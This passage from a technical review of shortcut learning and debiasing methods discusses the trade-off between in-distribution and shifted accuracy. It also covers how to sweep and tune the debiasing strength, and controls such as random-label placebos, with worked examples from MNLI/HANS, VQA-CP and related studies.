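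For the marker that matches the label 80% of the time, the baseline scored 86.49% in distribution and the model trained with random markers scored 78.94%. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty, which reduced reliance on this marker the most, scored 77.65%, a loss of 8.84 points from the baseline. The marker itself contributed about 7.5 of those points, and the other 1.3 are avoidable. The table applies the same subtraction to all three markers.

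| Planted marker | Baseline | Trained with random markers | Learned-mixin with penalty | Shortcut's contribution | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually matches the label | 86.49 | 78.94 | 77.65 | 7.55 | 1.29 |
| Rules out a label | 83.56 | 78.94 | 78.57 | 4.62 | 0.37 |
| Only sometimes reliable | 87.90 | 78.86 | 76.65 | 9.04 | 2.21 |

The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the smallest avoidable loss could be noise. But in all three cases, most of the loss comes from no longer using the marker.

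Clark and colleagues suggest that the avoidable part arises because their methods reduce the need to solve examples that the bias-only model already solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. For methods that reweight examples, a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)² / Σw², roughly indicates the size of this effect. For the marker that matches the label 80% of the time, debiased focal loss with an accurate bias-only model leaves the equivalent of 60% of the training data at γ = 1 and 28% at γ = 2. At γ ≈ 1.4, the value that makes this marker uninformative, 42% is left. Tuning γ therefore cannot remove this effect completely.

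Simple subtraction does not work for a model that still uses the marker. Reweighting scored 82.74% with the marker intact, which is above 78.94% only because the model still used the marker. A fairer comparison is with a random mixture, which sends some inputs to the baseline and the rest to the model trained with random markers. A mixture with 82.74% in-distribution accuracy would score 74.1% when the markers are random, compared with 75.44% for reweighting. The plain product of experts scored 76.27% with random markers, compared with 75.9% for a mixture matched to its in-distribution accuracy.

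Both methods did slightly better than the mixture, perhaps because their models use the marker mostly when the sentences leave the label unclear. The toy model has a fixed r and cannot do this, so its straight line is a modest standard for a real method. A debiased model that falls below such a line has lost accuracy it could have kept.

### Datasets where one accuracy rises as the other falls

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the conflict in commonly used datasets. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, and described five possible patterns:

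- A rising line, where models that do better on one test set also do better on the other. This is typical of mild shifts.
- A vertical line, where models have similar in-distribution accuracy but different shifted accuracy. Several sets of features fit the training data equally well, and only some of them work under shift.
- A low horizontal line, where the shift is so severe that no model does well on the shifted data.
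- No clear trend, where both accuracies vary, for example because the task is hard and training ends in solutions of different quality.
- A falling line, where the best models in distribution are not the best under shift.

Earlier in 2022, Wenzel and colleagues had reported the first four patterns in a large comparison of image classifiers, but they did not report a falling line. Teney and colleagues searched for one in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images for detecting tumour tissue. Its shifted test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

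They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed for pretraining. For each network, they retrained the last layer with ten new seeds and stopped after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinarily trained models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises copies that respond to the same features. This gave another 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies.

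For almost every pretrained network, longer ordinary training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy under shift. The more varied models extended this decline and made it obvious. They also showed that accuracy under shift rises with in-distribution accuracy up to a point before it falls.

The experiment shows that the same features can support models with different balances between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. It does not show what a particular λ would do, because none of these models had a debiasing term aimed at a known shortcut. Teney and colleagues note that methods with additional knowledge about the task beat both the highest in-distribution accuracy and the highest shifted accuracy among these models.

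They also tested five other datasets, using ordinary training and several standard methods for rebalancing or mixing examples, and report inverse patterns of varying strength on four of them. The trade-off was clear for Waterbirds and for sorting preprint abstracts from a later period into subject categories. For toxic internet comments, it was pronounced when they trained the whole language model and minimal when they trained only the last layer. For yearbook portraits, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. On the fifth dataset, hospital readmission, rebalancing the two classes improved both accuracies.

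#### Adding an unreliable feature

Teney and colleagues also give a theorem for linear regression. In their model, some features determine the outcome y in the same way everywhere. Each spurious feature equals y plus noise, and the amount of noise, α, differs between the training distribution and the shifted one. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the in-distribution loss, but it raises the loss on the shifted distribution if α changes enough.

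The simplest case has one spurious feature, no others, and an outcome with mean 0 and variance 1. With α = 0.5 in training, the best weight on the feature is 1/(1 + α²) = 0.8, and the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.2. If α rises to 2 under shift, the same weight gives an error of 2.6, far worse than the error of 1 without the feature. But if α rises only to 1, the error is 0.68 and the feature still helps. In this case, the feature does harm only when

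α²(shifted) > 1 + 2α²(training)

which here means an α above about 1.22. A feature can therefore become much less reliable under shift and still be worth using, and removing it would then lower both accuracies.

#### A recent test with a debiasing term

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues varied the training method directly and tested invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM needs training data from at least two environments where the shortcut has different strengths. For each environment, it penalises the model if rescaling the model's outputs would quickly reduce the loss there. A model that relies on the shortcut tends to incur this penalty because it is over-confident in one environment and under-confident in another.

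One study planted three types of shortcut in three text datasets and trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. In all nine combinations, invariant risk minimization (IRM) lowered in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and raised accuracy under shift, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The ratio of gain to loss varied widely. On film descriptions with an inserted word that usually matched the label, IRM gained 58.1 points under shift and lost 2.2 in distribution. On news articles with a different type of shortcut, it gained 45.5 and lost 11.7.

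The gains are large partly because the test sets reversed the shortcut completely, so a model that relied on it could score far below chance (14.7% on the film descriptions). Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ only by accuracy under shift, so a weaker penalty might have reduced in-distribution accuracy less.

### Studies where both accuracies rise together

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding. *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller and colleagues (2021), reports strong positive correlations between in-distribution and shifted accuracy for a wide range of models. The datasets include variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and wildlife photographs. If this always held, a drop in in-distribution accuracy would suggest a drop in shifted accuracy too. Wenzel and colleagues went further and advised practitioners who want robustness to concentrate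 on reducing in-distribution error.

Much of the disagreement between researchers comes from which models they compared. Suppose several architectures in the toy model follow the shortcut in half of the cases where it disagrees with the core cue, but their core cues are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Their in-distribution accuracies are 80%, 85% and 90%, and their shifted accuracies are 60%, 65% and 70%, so plotting one against the other gives a rising line. Models with the same core cue and different values of r form a falling line. Comparing many architectures mostly varies the quality of the core cue, whereas a debiasing term is meant to change r.

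Teney and colleagues showed this with their own data. They kept only the ordinarily trained models that had completed all ten passes, and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. The large differences in shifted accuracy between pretrained networks hid the smaller changes within each network.

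The choice of test data also matters. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading benchmarks and found that in most of them, accuracy under shift still rises with in-distribution accuracy. They argue that the shifts in these benchmarks do not make the shortcut harmful, so the benchmarks cannot measure robustness to it.

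A test set can also mix harmful and harmless cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks in which the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy breaks down. In the toy model, if the shortcut fails in only 10% of the shifted test set and works as usual in the rest, accuracy on the whole set is 80 + 6r. Relying on the shortcut then appears to help under shift, even though it lowers accuracy on the affected 10% to 80 − 30r.

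Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to produce a negative correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. A negative correlation therefore does not prove that a shortcut is responsible. Someone who sees the two accuracies move in opposite directions should also check whether the model's use of the suspected cue changes.

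### Improvements without a loss

Some experiments show gains on both measures. Clark and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA-CP with location questions left out. Their product of experts raised exact-match accuracy from 41.23% to 44.42% on location questions and from 59.27% to 60.02% on the ordinary development set. The second gain is small and may be noise, but there is no sign of a drop in accuracy.

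Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, SART, gives each training example a score S that is high if the example's gradient points away from the gradient on a validation set, or if it comes mostly from the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. SART then multiplies the example's loss by exp(−λS) and removes parts of the gradient that it treats as harmful. They trained a small transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. Robustness in the table is accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

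| λ | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.8 | 44.0 |
| 1.5 | 81.1 | 52.9 |
| 2.0 | 86.9 | 69.6 |
| 3.0 | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| 5.0 | 86.4 | 73.6 |

Both measures rose up to λ = 3 and then levelled off, so λ = 1 is worse than λ = 3 on both.

But the reported accuracy is measured under distribution shift. The training data follow the shortcut rule in 70% of examples and the true rule in 30%, while all test and validation examples follow the true rule. In the arithmetic task, the true rule is whether a + b is at least 10 and the shortcut is whether a is at least 5. If a and b are random digits, the two rules agree on 75 of the 100 possible pairs. If the shortcut rule supplies 70% of the training labels, as the description suggests, then on held-out data labeled the same way, a model that follows the shortcut would score 92.5% and one that has learned the true rule would score 82.5%. In-distribution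 accuracy may therefore have fallen as the reported accuracy rose.

The exact scores also call for caution, because the paper's main results report 92.5% accuracy and 87.9% robustness for what appear to be the same settings, well above the 87.6% and 74.2% in the table. SART also uses the validation set throughout training, which gives it information about the true rule that the training data alone do not provide.

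*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) provides better evidence that the conflict can disappear. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest of the five is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right label, but did not test any debiasing method. They then counted the runs that at some point correctly classified all 2,048 examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

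| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At a share of 90%, the two-layer models first learned the shortcut and got almost every example that contradicted it wrong. Many of them later learned the true rule, and their accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut stayed near 99% on average. There was no accuracy to lose, because the true rule predicts every label and the shortcut adds no information. In the toy model, this corresponds to a core cue that is always right.

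Chou and Hoang's proposed explanation is that once the model solves the shortcut-consistent examples with high confidence, those examples contribute very little to training, and the contradicting examples supply most of the gradient. By the end of training in the two-layer, two-head models, the gradient from the contradicting examples was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the consistent ones. When half the examples contradicted the shortcut, it carried no information about the label, neither group dominated, and no run succeeded.

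This also suggests that balancing the data completely, as some debiasing methods aim to do, can sometimes be counterproductive. But the result depends on the task. With a smaller range of integers, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in every run even with balanced data, and in a harder version with three labels, a one-layer model did best. Also, with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 15 of the 21 runs that succeeded at a 90% share later returned to near-shortcut performance.

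### Signs of avoidable loss

Outside such controlled experiments, the clearest sign that a loss of accuracy is avoidable is another method or setting that does better on both test sets. When Clark and colleagues trained their recurrent model on MNLI, learned-mixin with the entropy penalty lost 4.2 points of in-distribution accuracy and scored 53.35% on HANS. The plain product of experts lost 2.1 points and scored 53.69%. The difference on HANS is negligible, so about half of the in-distribution loss was avoidable.

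A second check is to look at examples without the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested each review with no inserted name, with the name that fits its label, and with the name that contradicts it.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
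| Name fits the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

A model that ignored the names and was otherwise unchanged would score 75.9% in every row. The fall from 87.0% to 75.9% in the second row is therefore expected when the model stops using the shortcut. Losing the shortcut doesn't explain the fall from 75.9% to 71.6% in the first row, because those reviews had no inserted name. One possible reason is that the names carry positive or negative associations from pretraining, so a strong penalty on them also weakens useful information about sentiment. At λ = 10, accuracy over all the shifted reviews was slightly above the baseline (74.5% against 73.9%), but the names still misled the model considerably. At λ = 100, accuracy over the same reviews fell to 70.4%.

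If every example contains the shortcut, it helps to separate the in-distribution examples where the shortcut is right from those where it is wrong. Giving up the shortcut should lower accuracy on the first set and raise it on the second. In the toy model with independent errors, going from r = 1 to r = 0 turns 18% of all predictions from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, the net loss of 10 points. If a debiased model does worse even where the shortcut is wrong, it has lost something other than the shortcut.

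The strength is high enough once accuracy with the shortcut intact minus accuracy with it randomised is close to zero. The model then barely relies on the shortcut, so any further loss of accuracy at a higher strength is avoidable. In the experiments of Clark and colleagues, learned-mixin with the penalty cut this gap to 0.9 points for the marker that usually matches the label. A negative gap means that the model has started to treat the shortcut as evidence against the label it usually accompanies.

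Training the baseline on a random subset of the data can show whether a smaller effective training set is causing the loss of accuracy. If the weights leave the equivalent of 42% of the examples, a baseline trained on a random 42% shows roughly how much accuracy is lost from that reduction alone. This baseline still uses the shortcut, so the comparison is most informative on examples without the shortcut. If the debiased model loses much more accuracy than this baseline does, the debiasing term is probably suppressing useful features as well.

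## Sweeping the strength and reading the curve

A sweep trains the same model at several strengths and measures both accuracies at each one, which gives the points of the trade-off curve. A careful sweep has seven steps:

1. Train at zero and at several other strengths, each a few times larger than the last, until shifted accuracy clearly falls.
2. Score each trained model on both in-distribution and shifted data, without retraining it in between.
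3. Retune the learning rate, training time and similar settings at each strength, or fix them on purpose and say so.
4. Repeat every strength with several random seeds.
5. Break both accuracies down by group, label or answer type.
6. Remove dominated settings. One setting dominates another if it does at least as well on both accuracies and better on at least one.
7. Run controls to find out whether a gain comes from removing the shortcut.

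### The range of strengths

Useful strengths can differ by a factor of hundreds between experiments, so evenly spaced values waste runs. A grid of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would miss a best value of 0.3. A grid of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 needs the same number of runs and covers two orders of magnitude. A second, finer sweep can then cover the most promising range.

The run with the strength set to zero is the baseline and a check on the code, since it should match a model trained the ordinary way. Methods that don't reduce to ordinary training at zero, such as learned-mixin, need a separate baseline.

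For the upper end of the sweep, Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, recommends widening the range if the best result lies near its edge. A sweep by Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* shows why. They trained BERT on MNLI with focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the model's own probability for the correct label. Debiased focal loss is similar but takes this probability from a bias-only model, which they did not use. The table gives averages over five runs.

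| γ | MNLI | HANS, all pairs | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 52.2 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 52.8 | 99.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 53.6 | 99.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 54.9 | 98.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 56.2 | 19.8 | 92.7 |

If the sweep had stopped at γ = 5, the best HANS score would have been at the edge of the range, and a higher γ might have looked promising. At γ = 10, the score falls again.

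The last two columns explain the fall. At γ = 10, the model has switched from answering "entailment" on almost every HANS pair to answering "non-entailment" on most of them. Its overall HANS score is still 4 points above the baseline and its MNLI score is only 2 points below, so the switch is hard to see from either score.

### Other settings and training time

Google divides the settings of an experiment into three kinds. Scientific settings are those whose effect the experiment measures. Nuisance settings need separate tuning for each value of the scientific setting to make the comparison fair. Fixed settings stay constant, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

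In a sweep, the strength is the scientific setting and the learning rate is usually a nuisance setting. A large penalty increases the gradients and a reweighting method can shrink them, so a learning rate that suits the baseline may not suit a high strength. Trying three learning rates at each of seven strengths, with five seeds, takes 105 training runs, compared with 35 for a single learning rate. Using one learning rate throughout is a reasonable way to save compute, but a drop in accuracy at high strengths might then come from the learning rate rather than the debiasing term.

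Training time can matter even more. Rajič and colleagues produced the results above with early stopping, which keeps the model version with the lowest validation loss. Without early stopping, their baseline's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 64.8% on HANS and from 83.8% to 84.1% on MNLI. The baseline with longer training therefore dominates every focal-loss setting in the table.

Without early stopping, the benefit of focal loss also nearly disappeared. The best focal-loss model scored 65.2% on HANS, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with 7.3 points with early stopping. Rajič and colleagues think early stopping had left their models undertrained, but they had no in-distribution evidence to justify training longer. This is part of the wider problem of choosing data for model selection.

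### Variation between seeds

A random seed determines details such as the starting weights of new layers and the order of the training examples, which can have little effect on accuracy in distribution and a large effect under shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

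Most of the variation was in one of the six categories of HANS, the non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Since this category makes up a sixth of HANS, it adds a standard deviation of about 2 points to the overall score.

Variation of this size can make a useless debiasing term look effective. Suppose someone trains one model at each of seven strengths and the term does nothing. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the seven will average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.7 points on HANS overall and 16 points in the most variable category.

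Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a standard formula for the number of runs needed at each of two settings:

n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the settings. With n runs at each setting, a test at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For a 1-point loss on MNLI, where σ is about 0.3, the formula gives 2 runs per setting. Detecting a 3-point gain on HANS overall, with σ = 2, takes 10, and detecting a 10-point gain in the most variable category, with σ = 12, takes 31. A sweep can therefore measure the loss in in-distribution accuracy quite precisely while leaving the gain in robustness uncertain.

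Larger models can have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned language models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. When they retrained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. They estimated that confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per configuration.

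But seed variation is sometimes small. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points over three seeds for two versions of its method on a benchmark of spurious correlations. Seed variation can also differ between test sets for the same model. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the baseline's AUC on one dataset was 99 ± 1 on the original distribution and 74 ± 15 where the shortcut was reversed. A few pilot runs at zero strength and at one high strength give a rough estimate of σ for each test set.

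An average can also mislead when the runs fall into separate clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses later work on the 100 BERT models, in which the models that did relatively well on rearranged words and the ones that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A higher average might then mean that more runs reached the better basin, even if no single run improved gradually. Plotting each run as its own point makes this visible.

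### A worked example on VQA-CP

An earlier paper by Damien Teney and others, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), shows how relying on an overall VQA-CP score can lead to choosing the wrong strength.

The paper's debiasing term pairs a copy of each training question with a random image and penalises the probability that the model gives to the original correct answer. The random image offers no real evidence for that answer, so a high probability suggests that the model is guessing from the question alone. The strength λ multiplies the penalty.

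The researchers held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set to measure in-distribution accuracy. They scored each trained model on both these questions and the shifted test set. Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy first and shifted accuracy second.

| Questions | Baseline | λ = 5 | λ = 12 | Inverted guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.73 / 38.82 | 59.28 / 51.15 | 54.24 / 55.37 | 24.35 / 31.81 |
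| Yes/no | 79.45 / 42.98 | 70.66 / 75.06 | 64.22 / 83.89 | 55.36 / 83.25 |
| Number | 49.59 / 12.18 | 43.06 / 24.30 | 34.40 / 41.60 | 11.12 / 49.30 |
| Other | 55.66 / 43.95 | 53.40 / 45.99 | 50.46 / 44.20 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

In the first row, raising λ from 5 to 12 lowers in-distribution accuracy by 5.0 points and raises shifted accuracy by 4.2, so someone who cares mainly about shifted accuracy would choose 12. But on "other" questions, such as those about objects or colours, λ = 5 is better on both measures. Compared with the baseline on these questions, λ = 12 loses 5.2 points in distribution and gains only 0.25 under shift.

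#### Why the overall score rises

The reason is that VQA-CP groups questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigns each group to either training or test. If the "yes" answers to one type of question are mostly in the training set, most of the "no" answers end up in the test set. The test distribution is therefore roughly the inverse of the training distribution.

The last column of the table shows the score from exploiting this fact alone. Inverted guessing uses only the first few words of the question and ignores the image. It counts the training answers for that question type, then guesses each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its count. If the training answers are 90 "yes" and 10 "no", it guesses "no" 90% of the time. This scores 83.25% on yes/no questions in the test set, more than any published method in the paper's comparison.

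A strong penalty has a similar effect because it lowers the score of the most common training answer, which on a yes/no question favours the opposite answer. At λ = 12, the model's yes/no accuracy under shift almost matches that of inverted guessing. However, its in-distribution accuracy on these questions is 64.22%, compared with 55.36% for guessing, so the model has still learned something beyond inversion.

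This doesn't work for "Other" questions. They have about 1,100 possible answers, so making the most common one less likely rarely leads the model to the right one.

The accuracies in the table imply that the test set is about 29% yes/no questions, 15% number questions and 56% "other". With these shares, yes/no and number questions account for all but about 0.1 of the 16.6 points gained overall from the baseline to λ = 12, and all but 1.1 of the 12.3 points gained at λ = 5.

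In an earlier result, overall accuracy on VQA-CP rose by a little over 3 points when Clark and colleagues added the entropy penalty to learned-mixin. The same breakdown by question type, taken from the 2020 paper's table, shows that accuracy rose from 14.61% to 31.12% on number questions but only from 45.58% to 46.97% on "other" questions, and did not improve on yes/no questions. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from number questions, which are also easy to improve by inverted guessing.

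#### How retraining hides the cost

At the time, most researchers working on VQA-CP instead measured in-distribution accuracy by training a second model with the same method on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP was made, and testing it there. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports both measurements. The table shows how many points the debiased model loses relative to the baseline.

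| Setting | Same model, held-out VQA-CP questions | New model, trained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 5, all questions | 5.45 | 0.71 |
| λ = 12, all questions | 10.49 | 2.69 |
| λ = 12, yes/no questions | 15.23 | 1.13 |

VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. Inverting the training distribution therefore does little damage. The model trained on VQA-CP is a different model from the one tested on VQA v2, and someone who deployed it would see the larger loss.

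This problem can arise with any dataset. If the second training set is more balanced, the shortcut is weaker there, so removing it appears to reduce accuracy less. Holding out a random part of the original training data avoids this, because both accuracies are then measured on the same model.

### Removing dominated settings

The paper also repeated the sweep with models trained and tested on "other" questions alone.

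| λ | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.14 | 45.96 |
| 1 | 58.19 | 46.60 |
| 2 | 57.52 | 47.85 |
| 3 | 57.60 | 47.79 |
| 4 | 56.89 | 47.95 |
| 5 | 56.81 | 47.77 |
| 6 | 56.27 | 47.52 |
| 8 | 54.93 | 47.01 |
| 10 | 54.07 | 46.72 |
| 12 | 53.27 | 46.20 |

Shifted accuracy peaks at λ = 4, and λ = 4 dominates every higher value. The strengths from 0 to 4 remain candidates, since each beats every other strength on at least one of the two accuracies. Raising λ from 0 to 2 lowers in-distribution accuracy by 1.6 points and raises shifted accuracy by 1.9, which is most of the possible gain. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers in-distribution accuracy by another 0.6 points and raises shifted accuracy by only 0.1.

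Small differences in such a table may be noise. An accuracy near 60% measured on 8,000 questions has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between seeds, and the accuracy on "other" questions is measured on only part of those 8,000. The scores don't establish an order among λ = 2, 3 and 4, or show that 5 is worse than 4. But λ = 12 is worse than λ = 4 by 3.6 points in distribution and 1.8 under shift. It is safer to discard a setting only if another setting is better by more than the noise on at least one accuracy and not worse by more than the noise on the other.

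The shifted scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each model at the training epoch where it did best on the test set, a common practice that they call flawed.

Breaking the scores down by question type should come before removing dominated settings. Neither λ = 5 nor λ = 12 dominates the other in the overall scores, so both would remain, but λ = 5 dominates λ = 12 on "other" questions. The choice among the remaining settings depends on the rule for choosing an operating point.

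### Whether the gain comes from removing the shortcut

Accuracy under shift can rise because the model was undertrained before, because its predictions became less confident, or because it now inverts the training answers. Controls can distinguish these causes from the model actually relying less on the shortcut.

#### A baseline tuned as carefully

The simplest control is to tune the baseline as carefully as the debiased model. If a sweep tries seven strengths, the baseline should get about seven runs with different training times, learning rates or amounts of weight decay. Otherwise the debiased model benefits from extra tuning as well as from the debiasing term.

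Baseline scores from other papers are a poor substitute for training the baseline yourself. Published HANS scores for ordinarily trained BERT range from about 52% to 65%, depending on details such as training time and the final classifier. A debiased model that scores 66% could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 14 points better than its baseline.

Du and colleagues placed a different classifier on top of BERT, so they reimplemented all the competing methods with that classifier. More recently, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) took results for competing methods from the original papers where possible. This saves computing time, but differences in training and tuning can affect the comparison.

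#### Random shortcut labels

A debiasing term given random information about the shortcut works like a placebo. It still changes the loss, but it no longer targets the examples or features that need correcting, so any remaining gain must come from some general effect of the term.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to base its answers on the image regions that people consider relevant. The gains on VQA-CP stayed the same when random judgments replaced the human ones. Training the models to use the regions that people considered irrelevant worked about as well.

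Du and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method, LTGR. It scores each training example by how much the model relies on a shortcut, then trains the model to be less confident on high-scoring examples. For the control, they assigned the scores to examples at random.

| Method and test set | Baseline | Real information | Random information | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
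| HINT, VQA-CP | 40.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 99% |
| SCR, VQA-CP | 40.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 100% |
| LTGR, HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 55.28 | 53% |
| LTGR, MNLI hard set | 75.38 | 77.12 | 73.66 | none |

For HINT and SCR, the relevant image regions contributed nothing measurable to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues think the methods help by making the model fit its training data less closely, which weakens its memory of the common training answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. The penalty uses no information about images or shortcuts, yet applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave the model 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

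On HANS, random scores produced about half of LTGR's gain, so at most 2.75 of the 5.86 points came from identifying the right examples. Even that difference is uncertain, because with three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, its standard error would be about 1.6 points. The MNLI hard set gives better evidence that the scores contain useful information, since random scores reduced accuracy there by 1.7 points while the real ones raised it by 1.7.

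Zheng and colleagues also ran ShortcutProbe with a randomly initialised shortcut detector instead of a trained one. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was lowest without the shortcut term, and even the random detector improved it. Part of the method's benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the right features.

A placebo does not always improve a model's results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to correct their models' answer format, and the share of answers in the wrong format fell from 24% to 2.5%. The share stayed flat when they used random rewards as a placebo, which supports the conclusion that the real reward caused the improvement.

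#### The wrong cue

A related control targets a cue that the model does not depend on. *UNMASK* describes an experiment on IMDB film reviews with eight features that looked like shortcuts but failed a test of whether they affected the model's predictions. Seven of eight debiasing methods changed in-distribution accuracy by no more than 0.5 points, and accuracy on three other sets of texts was mostly flat or lower. The eighth, LEACE, which removes information from the model's internal features, lowered accuracy on IMDB from 92.07% to 72.22%. These results come from a single seed, but they show that a flat curve can mean the term targets the wrong cue, and that a large loss does not show the model depended on a shortcut.

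#### Comparing whole curves

The sweep also helps check whether a gain in shifted accuracy is due to chance. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends showing that the effect of a debiasing term depends on its weight. A rise in shifted accuracy over several neighbouring strengths, followed by a fall, is less likely to be due to chance than a gain at a single strength.

This check cannot distinguish a real reduction in shortcut use from a general effect, because a random control can also have a smooth curve. It is better to run the control at several strengths, because the real and random versions may do best at different strengths, and comparing them at only one could exaggerate the benefit of knowing the shortcut. The fairest estimate of that benefit is the gap in shifted accuracy between the two curves at the same in-distribution accuracy.

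## Choosing the data on which to select

After a sweep, the mix of examples in the selection data can determine which strength is chosen. Suppose that 95% of the examples fit the shortcut and 5% contradict it. The baseline scores 98% on the examples that fit and 60% on those that contradict it, while a debiased model scores 93% and 85%. In the original proportions, the baseline scores higher overall, at 96.1% to 92.6%. If both kinds of example count equally, the debiased model scores higher, at 89% to 79%.

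Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, express this dependence as a weighted accuracy:

Acc(a) = Σ p_g^a · Acc_g / Σ p_g^a

Here p_g is the share of group g in the data, Acc_g is the accuracy on that group, and the exponent a sets the weighting. Setting a = 1 weights the groups by their share of the data, a = 0 weights them equally, and a = −1 gives most of the weight to rare groups. In the example above, the two models tie at a ≈ 0.55.

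Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each debiasing method on CelebA, varying the learning rate and weight decay, and selected one version at each of seven values of a from −1 to 2. Test accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied most for upweighting of rare groups, group DRO (which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss) and RUBi (which uses a bias-only model to reweight examples). The two methods whose accuracy on this group varied least did no better than the baseline.

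### The shifted test set

The simplest option is to choose the strength with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. This was common in early work because many shifted sets came without a development set. Clark and colleagues reported tuning their entropy weight this way in 2019. Utama and colleagues kept a default setting in 2020 because they had no shifted development set.

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 16 debiasing methods for VQA-CP v2, which has no official validation set, and marked 14 as having selected models on the test set.

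Tuning the strength on the shifted test set selects the value with the highest shifted accuracy, no matter how much in-distribution accuracy falls. It also inflates the reported score, because the best of several runs is usually ahead partly by chance.

A larger problem is that a shifted test set usually represents conditions that nobody has observed yet. Once researchers have tuned on it, the score measures how well the method works when they know the shift in advance.

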